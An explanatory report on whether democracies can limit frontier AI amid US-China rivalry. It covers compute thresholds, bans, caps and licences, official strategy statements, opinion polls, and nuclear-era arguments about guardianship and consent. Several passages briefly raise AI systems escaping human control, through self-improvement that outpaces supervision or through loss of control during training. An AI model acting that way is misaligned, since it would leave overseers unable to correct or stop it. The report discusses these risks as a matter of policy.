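# Whether democracies can limit frontier AI when governments treat it as strategically essential

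## What would it mean for a democracy to limit a strategic technology?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building their successors. Democracies already limit many dangerous technologies. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, and a drug needs approval before a pharmacy can sell it. Frontier AI differs in that the governments of the United States and China, the two leading countries in the field, regard it as a source of national power. This gives them a reason to resist limits even where the limits would make people safer.

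The conflict was visible in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults surveyed by the polling centre AP-NORC from the 24th to the 28th said AI was developing too quickly. On the 26th, President Donald Trump told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" for AI, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). He cited China as the reason, saying that people calling for brakes wanted to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot".

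### The basic terms

Public consent means that the people subject to a course of action approve it through an election, a legislature, a referendum or a comparable procedure. It differs from public opinion, which polls measure. Most adults can think AI is moving too fast without anyone having voted for a remedy, and a legislature can consent to a policy that most people dislike. A collective limit is a binding rule by which a public authority forbids, caps, delays or licenses a technology for everyone under its authority. A company's promise to hold back a model is not a collective limit, because the company can withdraw the promise and its competitors never made it.

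Any limit on frontier AI needs some way to tell the frontier from everything else. The usual yardstick is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed reached in practice × seconds of training

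A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. For instance, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. But training compute doesn't measure ability, so as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can be as capable as an older model above it.

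Superintelligence has had two meanings since September 2026. To AI companies and researchers, it means AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all tasks, which Giella (2026) describes as still hypothetical in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. On 29 September, however, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Giella found some agencies still using "AI" in December. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one, which could include spam filters. An American promise to lead in "super intelligence" is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a plan to build superintelligence.

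Superintelligence might arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human work, and those systems build better ones again. This possibility raises the stakes for both sides of the dispute over limits. If it is right, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can close it, which makes slowing down look reckless. The same process could also outpace people's ability to supervise it. In a recent essay that Giella quotes, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubted that humanity could keep control of unconstrained self-improvement.

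### Kinds of limit

A ban forbids an activity outright. A ban on all AI would outlaw translation software and much medical imaging, so a workable ban has to name something narrower, such as superintelligence or self-improvement without human supervision. But superintelligence does not yet exist, and developers learn much of what a model can do only by training and testing it. A ban would therefore have to apply at some earlier point that an inspector can observe.

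A cap limits a quantity. A law might forbid any single training run above 10^27 FLOP and leave smaller runs unrestricted. A delay limits timing. A law might ban runs of a given size until a certain year, or require six months of testing between the end of training and release. Caps and delays can be combined into pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Suppose developers would quadruple the size of their largest training runs every year, but a law sets a cap that only doubles each year. After three years, the largest run would be 8 times its original size instead of 64 times. Developers would have reached that size in eighteen months without the law, so the law would have delayed them by eighteen months, at least in compute.

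A licence lets an activity go ahead once a regulator has approved the particular case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a rule of this type for the United States, based on the Federal Aviation Administration. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies the rule would bind. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's deployment, but not its training, and only if the model posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. Requiring a licence to train would be a much stronger rule. Amodei allows that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments may then need harsher measures.

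Governments can also restrict sites and inputs. Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that many American communities are trying to block data centres, the computing warehouses in which AI runs. Local refusals limit frontier AI only if so many towns deny permits that companies run short of places to build. The main restriction on inputs is the United States' control of advanced chip exports, which the administration pledged to enforce more strictly in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). These controls are meant to hold back adversaries, but a government that relies on them accepts that limiting inputs can slow AI development somewhere.

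Restrictions on use forbid particular applications of a technology without limiting the technology itself. For example, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among the Trump administration's achievements an order that stops the federal government's own agencies from using models with ideological biases.

How hard the question is depends on these differences. A rule about what federal agencies may buy has little or no effect on the country's position in its race with China, and a democracy can pass many such rules without testing the strategic claim. A ban, a low cap or a long delay affects that position directly, as does a licence to the extent that testing takes time and regulators sometimes refuse. Much also depends on whether the rule contains a security exception, a clause or practice that exempts military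 or national-security activity from rules that bind everyone else. A cap on commercial training runs that exempted the armed forces would be a collective limit in form, but it would allow the part of AI development that most worries rival governments to continue.

### What makes a technology strategically essential

A technology is strategically essential when a government believes that it must have the technology, or lead in it, to keep its security or power relative to rivals. A technology can meet this definition even if the government is wrong. Rivals' progress matters more for some technologies than for others. A vaccine protects a country just as well after its neighbours acquire it, whereas an advantage in missile accuracy shrinks with every rival that catches up. When officials consider limiting a technology like the missile, they weigh how far the country would fall behind its rivals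 as well as the benefits it would lose. A limit that would do little harm if every country accepted it would do much more harm to a country that accepted it alone.

AI resembles both. A new drug discovered with AI's help works in every country, but AI also has military uses. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, predicted in 2025 that the armies of the future would consist of AI-powered drones and robots (Axios, *Trump's America-First AI risk*, 2025). Some people who want limits agree that AI is strategic. Amodei argues that the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview proved that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence, and this is part of his case for binding regulation. He and the president draw different conclusions from AI's importance.

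### How Washington states its aim

The fullest American statement is the Action Plan of July 2025. It opens with Trump calling it "a national security imperative" to achieve and keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Michael Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction, compare the AI race to the race to the Moon. They argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap economic and military benefits, so American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". The White House included research on controlling AI and testing of frontier models for national-security risks in the plan, but presented both as work for a country that is winning. The officials never cite those risks in the introduction as a reason to go slower.

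Later documents repeat the claim. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the November order that set up a national programme of AI for science, Trump speaks of a "race for global technology dominance". A month later, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he links leadership in AI to national and economic security and to "dominance across many domains".

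The record of mid-2026 is less uniform. To keep the lead over China, Trump dropped plans in May to sign an order on AI, according to The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep 'lead' over China* (2026). He then signed one on 2 June. In that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledges a paragraph later that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" on which agencies must act together. Officials can therefore use security to argue for or against government control of AI, depending on whether they fear the technology or the rival more.

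What the United States would win is also less clear than the language of racing suggests. Sacks defined victory as the point at which "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", meaning American chips, models and software. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, describing a similar goal, which is to have as much of the world's AI use as possible run through American models on American hardware. Both men define winning as market share. A country could lead by that measure while accepting a cap on its largest training runs, provided its ordinary models stayed better or cheaper than Chinese ones. But the Action Plan also demands that America have the most powerful AI systems in the world, and a cap might well conflict with that. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New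 American Security, a Washington think tank, sees a further tension between proclaiming "dominance" and persuading allies to build on American technology, when some of them are already uneasy about relying on American cloud companies.

### How Beijing states its aim

China called AI a strategic technology earlier, in the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of 2017. The plan, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, also described AI as a new focus of international competition, tied it to national security, and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses mostly on adoption. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

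Chinese leaders speak about AI to foreign audiences in a very different tone from Trump's. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for a global effort to develop and govern AI and objected to the "overstretching" of national security, as Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. A month earlier, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States and warned against dividing the world into rival spheres, according to Tian, in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*. These statements warrant some skepticism, because American chip controls hurt China and a country that is behind gains more from sharing than the leader does. Trump gave the leader's view in September, telling reporters that "when you're leading,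 you don't open it up to each other". Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance* also reports that Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool with Chinese founders, which is consistent with a government that sees AI as an asset to guard.

Observers disagree about what China is racing towards. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) before China does. Those who share its view can cite Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who has named artificial general intelligence as the firm's goal, and Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, who has spoken of superintelligence. Those who think Beijing mainly wants economic use can cite the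 state's own plans, which include percentage targets for adoption but no date for building AI that outthinks people.

China's published plans suggest that it wants AI mainly for economic purposes, but they are not conclusive. A government is unlikely to disclose a secret programme in a public policy document, and the state may adopt a company's ambitions once they look achievable. If China mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, it could accept a ceiling on the most extreme systems with little disruption to its own plans, but if it is racing for superintelligence, the ceiling would forbid what it is trying to build. A government can treat AI as strategic and still regulate it. The Star reported that China's rule-making on AI was speeding up in 2026, while the United States still had no comprehensive AI law.

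### The sceptical argument

Many people who would welcome a limit do not expect a meaningful one. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged significant safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

1. Citizens of a democracy may want a limit on frontier AI, and may even want it by a large majority.
2. Their government regards frontier AI as strategically essential. When the public's wishes meet a claim of national security, the security claim prevails, whether by open refusal, by secrecy or through a security exception.
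3. Rivals will not reciprocate. A country that limits itself without a matching commitment, which is unilateral restraint, hands them the lead.
4. An agreement could in principle bind all the rivals at once, but it would need verification, some means for each party to check that the others are keeping it. No such means would catch a determined cheat, so no prudent government will rely on the agreement.
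5. Democracies will therefore adopt no limit that slows frontier AI, or will abandon it once it begins to cost them.

Some sceptics argue that limits are futile, and others that they are dangerous. The claim that limits are dangerous depends on the third and fourth steps, because a limit that only one side kept would weaken that side. The claim that they are futile can hold without those steps. Even if Beijing were willing to reciprocate and inspectors could verify compliance, officials in Washington might go on invoking China, and voters might have no way to overrule them. But the second step is weaker if the third or fourth fails, since a government that could trust its rival to stop would lose its best reason for refusing limits that its own citizens want.

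The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that any serious limit would make a country lose its lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Star, disagrees and says governments can regulate AI for safety without compromising innovation. His claim is more plausible for a licence that delays a release by some weeks than for a ban. Those who think agreement is possible add that the rivals share some fears. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, analysts said before Trump and Xi met in May 2026 that both sides' worries included autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons. Shared fears give each side a reason to bargain, but no way to know whether the other is cheating. Each step of the sceptical argument is a claim about how voters, officials or rival states behave, which the report goes on to test against the evidence.

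## What do citizens want, and does fear of a rival change it?

Sceptics accept that citizens may want a limit on frontier AI. In American polls from autumn 2026, most respondents did want one, but the size of the majority depended on what the pollster said the country might lose by going slower.

### American opinion in September 2026

The AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults called AI development too fast is among the more reliable ones. Labow explains that the pollsters interviewed 2,140 people, online and by telephone, from a randomly selected panel that represents the population, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Another 27% thought the pace about right and only 8% thought it too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The question covered only the pace of development, not what anyone should do about it.

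The same pollsters asked how important various aims should be to the government. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. About half gave promoting innovation that rating, and slightly under half gave it to competing with China. Respondents could rate every aim highly, so the ratings don't show which aim they would give up for another.

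*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". In the same survey, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% wanted them to slow down.

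More of Quinnipiac's respondents worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing harm (33%). People with the first worry may be satisfied with safeguards on the models companies release, while those who fear losing control of AI systems have a reason to restrict training too.

Opinion on superintelligence is also negative, though by a smaller margin. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. The firm used the term in roughly the researchers' sense, not Trump's, and gave scientific research, strategy and persuasion as examples of what such AI would do better than people. Of those surveyed, 58% opposed companies building such AI, and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. Some respondents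 might accept a government project, and others might dislike the idea without wanting a law, so opposing companies that build superintelligence does not necessarily mean supporting a ban.

### What changes when the question names China

Two weeks before the Quinnipiac survey, a Politico poll had much less decisive results (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Although 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, they split on whether it was acceptable "to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Many, especially Trump voters, also prioritized keeping a lead over China and other countries.

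A majority still favored caution in two other polls that named China. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks, and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, and the rest chose rapid advancement (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The polling firm Change Research put a harder choice to 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. More Republicans supported this position than opposed it.

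The wording explains some of the difference. Fox's careful option mentioned only managing risk, so respondents could choose it without conceding anything to China. The cautious options in the Politico and Change Research polls both involved accepting that the US might fall behind, but Politico asked about slowing down and Change Research asked about stricter rules. A voter who thinks good rules needn't slow development much can favour them and still oppose a slowdown. The polls also took place in different months and sampled different groups, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the word "China". To measure that effect, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of one sample the same question, naming China to only one half.

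Americans care about leading in AI, but most don't care intensely. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. In it, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Change Research found similarly mixed views in March 2025, when majorities wanted to keep America's lead and also wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. These voters want both, but more of them favor the rules when the two conflict.

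Pew also asked which country was ahead. 12% said the United States, 36% said China, 18% said the two were about equal, and a third weren't sure. Few Americans share Trump's belief that the country leads China by a lot. It is hard to say how this affects opinion, because people who think China is ahead have no lead to lose by being careful but may feel more urgency about catching up.

### Party and age

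Party explains part of the split. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The margin of error is wider for one party's supporters than for the whole sample, so the Republican figure is hard to distinguish from half. Republicans put more weight on the race. In Pew's survey, 54% of them thought it extremely or very important to lead, compared with 34% of Democrats. AP-NORC found that the two parties' supporters largely agreed on keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Mentioning China therefore shifts a question from issues on which the parties largely agree to one that divides them.

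Political leaders probably widen that difference. Trump has repeatedly told his supporters that slowing down would help China, and people who know little about a subject often adopt the views of politicians they trust. Most Americans' knowledge of AI is "broad, but not deep", according to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Their views could therefore change if the leaders they trust changed course.

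Views also differ by age. Pew Research Center found that 56% of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the speed of development than people over 60. Because older Americans vote at higher rates, the electorate probably supports the race somewhat more than the general adult population that pollsters usually survey.

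### Experiments with a named rival

A survey experiment can isolate the effect of a rival because the researcher randomly chooses who reads about it. Singer (2024) used this method in Britain and Taiwan for an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security*.

In the British study, respondents first considered whether their government should buy surveillance cameras from a British firm, at either £100 or £200 each. Singer then offered them cameras of the same quality from a foreign firm, American for some respondents and Chinese for others, at the same price or half of it. Britons weighed the price when the seller came from an allied country, but treated a purchase from China as a security question.

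The Taiwanese study is closer to the dispute over AI, because it measured what people would give up to stay ahead. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, which brings it income and also some protection, since other countries depend on it. In May and June 2024 Singer surveyed 2,501 people there. Some read about American efforts to catch up with Taiwan in high-end chips, some about Chinese efforts, and others about neither. Singer then asked whether they would accept a 10% rise in the cost of living in return for export controls that would preserve Taiwan's advantage.

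Reading about Chinese competition made people 7% more likely, on average, to accept the cost. Reading about American competition had no effect, so competition increased acceptance only when the competitor was an adversary. The effect is modest. If 50 people in 100 would have accepted the cost anyway, a 7% increase raises the number to 53 or 54, and even an increase of seven percentage points would raise it only to 57.

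In Singer's study, the information about China changed the views of supporters of the governing Democratic Progressive Party, which emphasises Taiwan's separateness from China, but not those of supporters of the two opposition parties. Nationalist Party (KMT) voters were 27% less likely than the governing party's voters to accept the higher cost of living, a gap nearly four times as large as the effect of reading about China. People in their twenties were 11% less likely to accept it than people over 70. The party and age gaps are correlations, so other differences between the groups may explain them. Still, the pattern resembles the American one, in which a rival matters most to older people and to supporters of the party that talks about it most.

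It is unclear how far the result applies to AI. Singer describes Taiwan as an extreme case, where nearly all the technology belongs to one firm and losing it could threaten the country's existence. He expects Americans to worry less about losing their advantage in chips, because the United States has other critical technologies. But he thinks they might still accept substantial price rises to protect something as important as frontier AI.

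Singer also measured a different kind of sacrifice, asking people to pay money to keep a technology that posed no danger to them. An American who rejects a limit on AI for fear of China accepts a risk from the technology itself, and willingness to pay higher prices is weak evidence of willingness to run that risk. The Taiwanese were also paying for export controls, which restrict industry, so fear of a rival can evidently raise support for government control when the control hurts the rival. Similarly, Change Research found that most American voters want to slow China's AI development, which suggests there would be broad support for controls on chip exports alongside doubts about a slowdown at home.

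### Holding a view and voting on it

Even a large majority has little influence if its members vote on other matters. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI ranked last among 13 issues they said they cared about. The pollsters were working for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose unsuccessful run for Congress made him a leading target of the AI industry. His organisation would presumably have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the low one more credible.

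A different question produced a far more encouraging result for supporters of limits. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on 29 September, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI. The two findings are compatible, because a voter may prefer such a candidate, other things being equal, but still choose between actual candidates based on the cost of living.

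Voters who want to act on AI may not know which party to choose. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults said the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted. But voters in Quinnipiac's poll favoured the Democrats by 42% to 29%, and only 13% said there was no difference. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only if a voter volunteered it, which probably pushed many people without a real preference into naming a party. It also surveyed registered voters, who tend to have firmer party loyalties than adults in general.

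Trump's poor rating on AI is weaker evidence of a backlash than it looks, because much of the discontent may be with Trump in general. Fortune reports that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but a Quinnipiac poll found that 61% of registered voters disapproved of his overall performance as president.

Public opinion has more political force where AI affects people locally. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* describes a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults from March 2026, in which 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Their leading reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). Data centres later became an issue in several major races before the November midterm elections. But people who object to higher electricity bills can block a site without having any view on superintelligence, and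 they may drop the objection if the company pays for its own power.

### Other democracies

In the widest comparison, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents took part in a conjoint experiment, choosing between two invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and worked at the national or international level. Because the features varied independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a proposal's appeal.

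Safety mattered most to respondents. A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first, roughly the difference between winning 56% and 44% of the time. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. Respondents also preferred government to private authority, and international to national rules, but only about a quarter as strongly. They preferred safety for AI in warfare as well as in workplaces and policing, and they favoured international rules most for warfare. This is some evidence that the public would not want military AI exempted from regulation on security grounds, though the researchers did not ask about such an exemption.

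Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices. In American polls, the parties diverge most over competition with China, which Lundgren and Tallberg did not include in their proposals. The American divide may therefore owe more to rivalry with China and to the president than to a general dislike of regulation among conservatives, though the comparison is loose because the ideology result pools all seven countries. The experiment also understates the difficulty of the choice governments face, because giving up "innovation" is a milder sacrifice than giving up a lead over a hostile power.

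In Britain, 45% of adults see AI as a risk to society and 16% as an opportunity, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026). The institute, which wants governments to adopt AI quickly, attributes such figures to doubts about governments' competence and argues that better public services would persuade people. It may be partly right, since fears about jobs and energy bills often predate AI. But Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents preferred safety most strongly when they thought AI itself was risky and unpredictable, which distrust of government doesn't explain. In their data, trust in government made no difference to support for regulation.

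### Chinese opinion

The Tony Blair Institute reports trust in AI at 68% in China and 76% in India, and describes it as low in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. But trust in AI can coexist with support for regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg found support for regulation highest in China, Britain and the United States. Their Chinese respondents preferred government authority to that of firms, and national rules to international ones. They also leaned towards safety over innovation, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.072).

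Survey results from China warrant more caution than results from elsewhere. People in an authoritarian state may hesitate to criticise official policy, even to a private polling company, and the AI industry is a national project there. The state would welcome both high trust in AI and a preference for government authority. The preference for national rules is harder to explain this way, because Chinese leaders publicly call for global governance of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg matched the sample to the population by age, sex and education, but a commercial survey panel may still miss poorer and rural people. The results give no sign that the Chinese public is demanding an AI race whatever the consequences, or pressing its government to slow down. The government could ignore either demand, because it faces no competitive elections.

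### Which limits have a stable majority

Public pessimism about AI has lasted long enough to seem like more than a reaction to one month's news. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. Quinnipiac found almost the same share, 53%, in September. Change Research found majority support for stricter rules in two surveys a year apart, even when its questions mentioned a competitive disadvantage. But a commentator at The Argument, an American magazine that runs its own polls, thinks public opinion on AI is still forming and no part of it is stable yet. Lundgren and Tallberg also expect views to change as people experience the technology's effects. A serious accident could strengthen demand for limits, and a Chinese breakthrough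 with obvious military uses could weaken it.

Public support is firmest for compulsory safety standards. The 86% who backed them in Quinnipiac's poll accepted that development would be slower, and a majority that large is unlikely to be reversed by different wording. In the terms used earlier, they support something like a licence, but only in principle, since the question didn't specify who would set the standards or whether a regulator could stop a model's release. Voters are less sure that the rules should come from the state. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, reported by Balara (2026), nearly eight in ten said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but slightly more assigned a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%). Respondents could name both, and many probably wanted companies to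 behave well and officials to make sure they did. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

A smaller majority opposes building superintelligence, but the 58% figure comes from one survey, which can't show that the majority is stable. Support for a general slowdown depends heavily on the terms. Three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop when the question didn't mention losing to China, while Politico's respondents were divided when a slowdown meant falling behind. There is therefore no dependable majority for unilateral restraint if it means losing the lead. A slowdown that China matched would probably be more popular, because it wouldn't require the US to fall behind. But Americans are not drawn to international rules for their own sake. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, they showed no clear preference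 between international and national rules.

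## Should the public decide, or those with expertise and secrets?

Most voters want safety standards, but that doesn't settle whether voters should decide. Gold reports that Democrats and Republicans polled for Bores's organisation agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should determine AI's future. Choosing between the public and billionaires is easier than choosing between the public and the officials and scientists who know more, keep some of what they know secret, and claim to act on the public's behalf. Political theorists have argued over the second choice for decades in the case of nuclear weapons.

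### Dahl's case against guardianship

Guardianship is rule by an elite with the knowledge to see what is good for the public and the virtue to pursue it. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) traces the idea to Plato and Confucius. He tests it on nuclear weapons because the need for guardians seemed greatest there. Few policy issues are as complex, and none could harm as many people.

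Dahl replies that decisions about nuclear weapons are partly moral. Drawing on a 1983 letter by America's Catholic bishops, he lists five questions. Can a nuclear war be justified? May a country threaten one in order to prevent it? When, if ever, may it use the weapons, and against which targets? When would surrender be better than fighting on? Training as a physicist or a general does not make someone's answers better than other people's, and Dahl suspects the work may even dull their moral sense.

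Dahl also doubts experts' practical judgement, because it often rests on untested assumptions about how the world behaves. When the United States decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By the time he wrote, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads.

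His most important argument concerns risk. Dahl imagines two strategies, one more likely to prevent nuclear war but deadlier if it fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first carries a 2% chance of a war that kills everyone in the country, and the second an 8% chance of a war that kills a quarter of the population. Expected deaths are 2% of the population in both cases. Experts might estimate those percentages, though Dahl thinks even the probabilities are usually guesses. The choice depends on how much worse it is to lose a whole country than a quarter of it, and no expertise can settle that. Choosing between slowing frontier AI and racing is similar, since it means weighing a catastrophe for everyone against a smaller but perhaps more likely loss of power to a rival.

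Dahl supports the point with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One programme would save 200 for certain, and another had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first. When the experimenters described the same programmes in terms of deaths, most chose the second, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. This undermines the claim that experts choose more rationally and so should have special authority over acceptable risk. But voters do no better, and American support for an AI slowdown also shifts with the wording of the question, so Dahl's argument doesn't show that voters judge such risk well.

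His case for voters therefore depends largely on what happens when rulers are wrong. Citizens who delegate authority can take it back, but under guardianship they can recover it only by revolution. Twentieth-century regimes that claimed to be guardians received distorted information from frightened subordinates and never found a reliable way to select good rulers or remove bad ones. If the test is whether citizens can take authority back, an AI regulator that a legislature can overrule is not a guardian, however expert its staff, but an official whose decisions voters never learn about is close to being one.

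Van Buuren, who like Dahl wants more democratic control, poses a serious challenge to Dahl's alternative in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), arguing that such control must fail even without guardians. Nobody can reverse a launch, so holding leaders to account afterwards achieves little, and many of the people a nuclear war would harm have no vote in the country that starts it. Rejecting guardianship may therefore improve a country's procedures without giving it adequate democratic control of the weapon.

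### Scarry on consent

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons have already replaced democracy with something like monarchy. She recalls Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up a telephone and seventy million people would be dead twenty-five minutes later, which she thinks accurately describes every president's power in the nuclear age. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) reports that she calls such arms "out of ratio" weapons, meaning that they let very few people kill very many.

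Scarry's objection concerns consent. In remarks quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Scarry thoughts* (2014), she compares nuclear weapons to torture, to which the injured person gives no consent at all, and contrasts both with conventional war, which allows consent at many levels. People can withhold consent from a conventional war because it needs soldiers to keep fighting and a legislature to keep funding it, but a nuclear launch gives them almost no opportunity to do so.

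Van Buuren accepts that launch power is concentrated but disputes that the weapons alone cause this. One leader needs sole control only if the country's strategy requires fast and certain retaliation. India plans to retaliate after a delay, which in principle leaves time to consult more people. Other critics find Scarry's argument too remote from politics. Business Standard's *Absolute power* calls it "legally interesting but highly abstract", and Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control* complains that she gives little credit to decades of arms-control work by American scientists and officials, and seems not to use Dahl. These reviews weaken her account of how the problem arose and what might solve it, but mostly do not affect her point about consent.

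There is more hope for AI in one respect: building a frontier model takes months of work by many people in large, visible buildings, so a legislature has time to refuse. But consent has to come earlier than it does for a weapon. Van Buuren notes that when legislators approve a nuclear budget, they consent to having an arsenal, not to any particular use of it. If developers could lose control of an AI system during training or internal testing, building it would expose the public to the danger, and a vote on whether to release it would come too late.

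### The case for guardianship

Supporters of guardianship can cite Dahl himself, who wrote in a 1953 essay that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). He was describing how policy worked, not recommending it, but he had in mind pressures such as secrecy and shortage of time, which also apply to frontier AI.

Some facts about AI are dangerous to publish, such as how spies learned of a rival's progress or which computer systems a new model can break into. A policy can also depend on secrecy. Van Buuren points out that if voters openly decided to keep nuclear weapons but never use them, they would weaken the deterrent. A government bargaining with Beijing might want to hide that its voters would accept a slowdown even without a deal.

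Much of the decision does not require secret information, however. Voters can say how much risk they will accept without seeing a model's code, and a small group of legislators can examine the classified evidence for them. Secrecy also hides officials' mistakes. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, secrecy helped expose thousands of civilians to radiation during French nuclear tests in Polynesia. But this argument fails when the decision depends on the secret itself. If officials say that classified intelligence shows China is weeks from a breakthrough, voters cannot check the claim or safely ignore it, and legislators who have seen the evidence cannot explain their votes.

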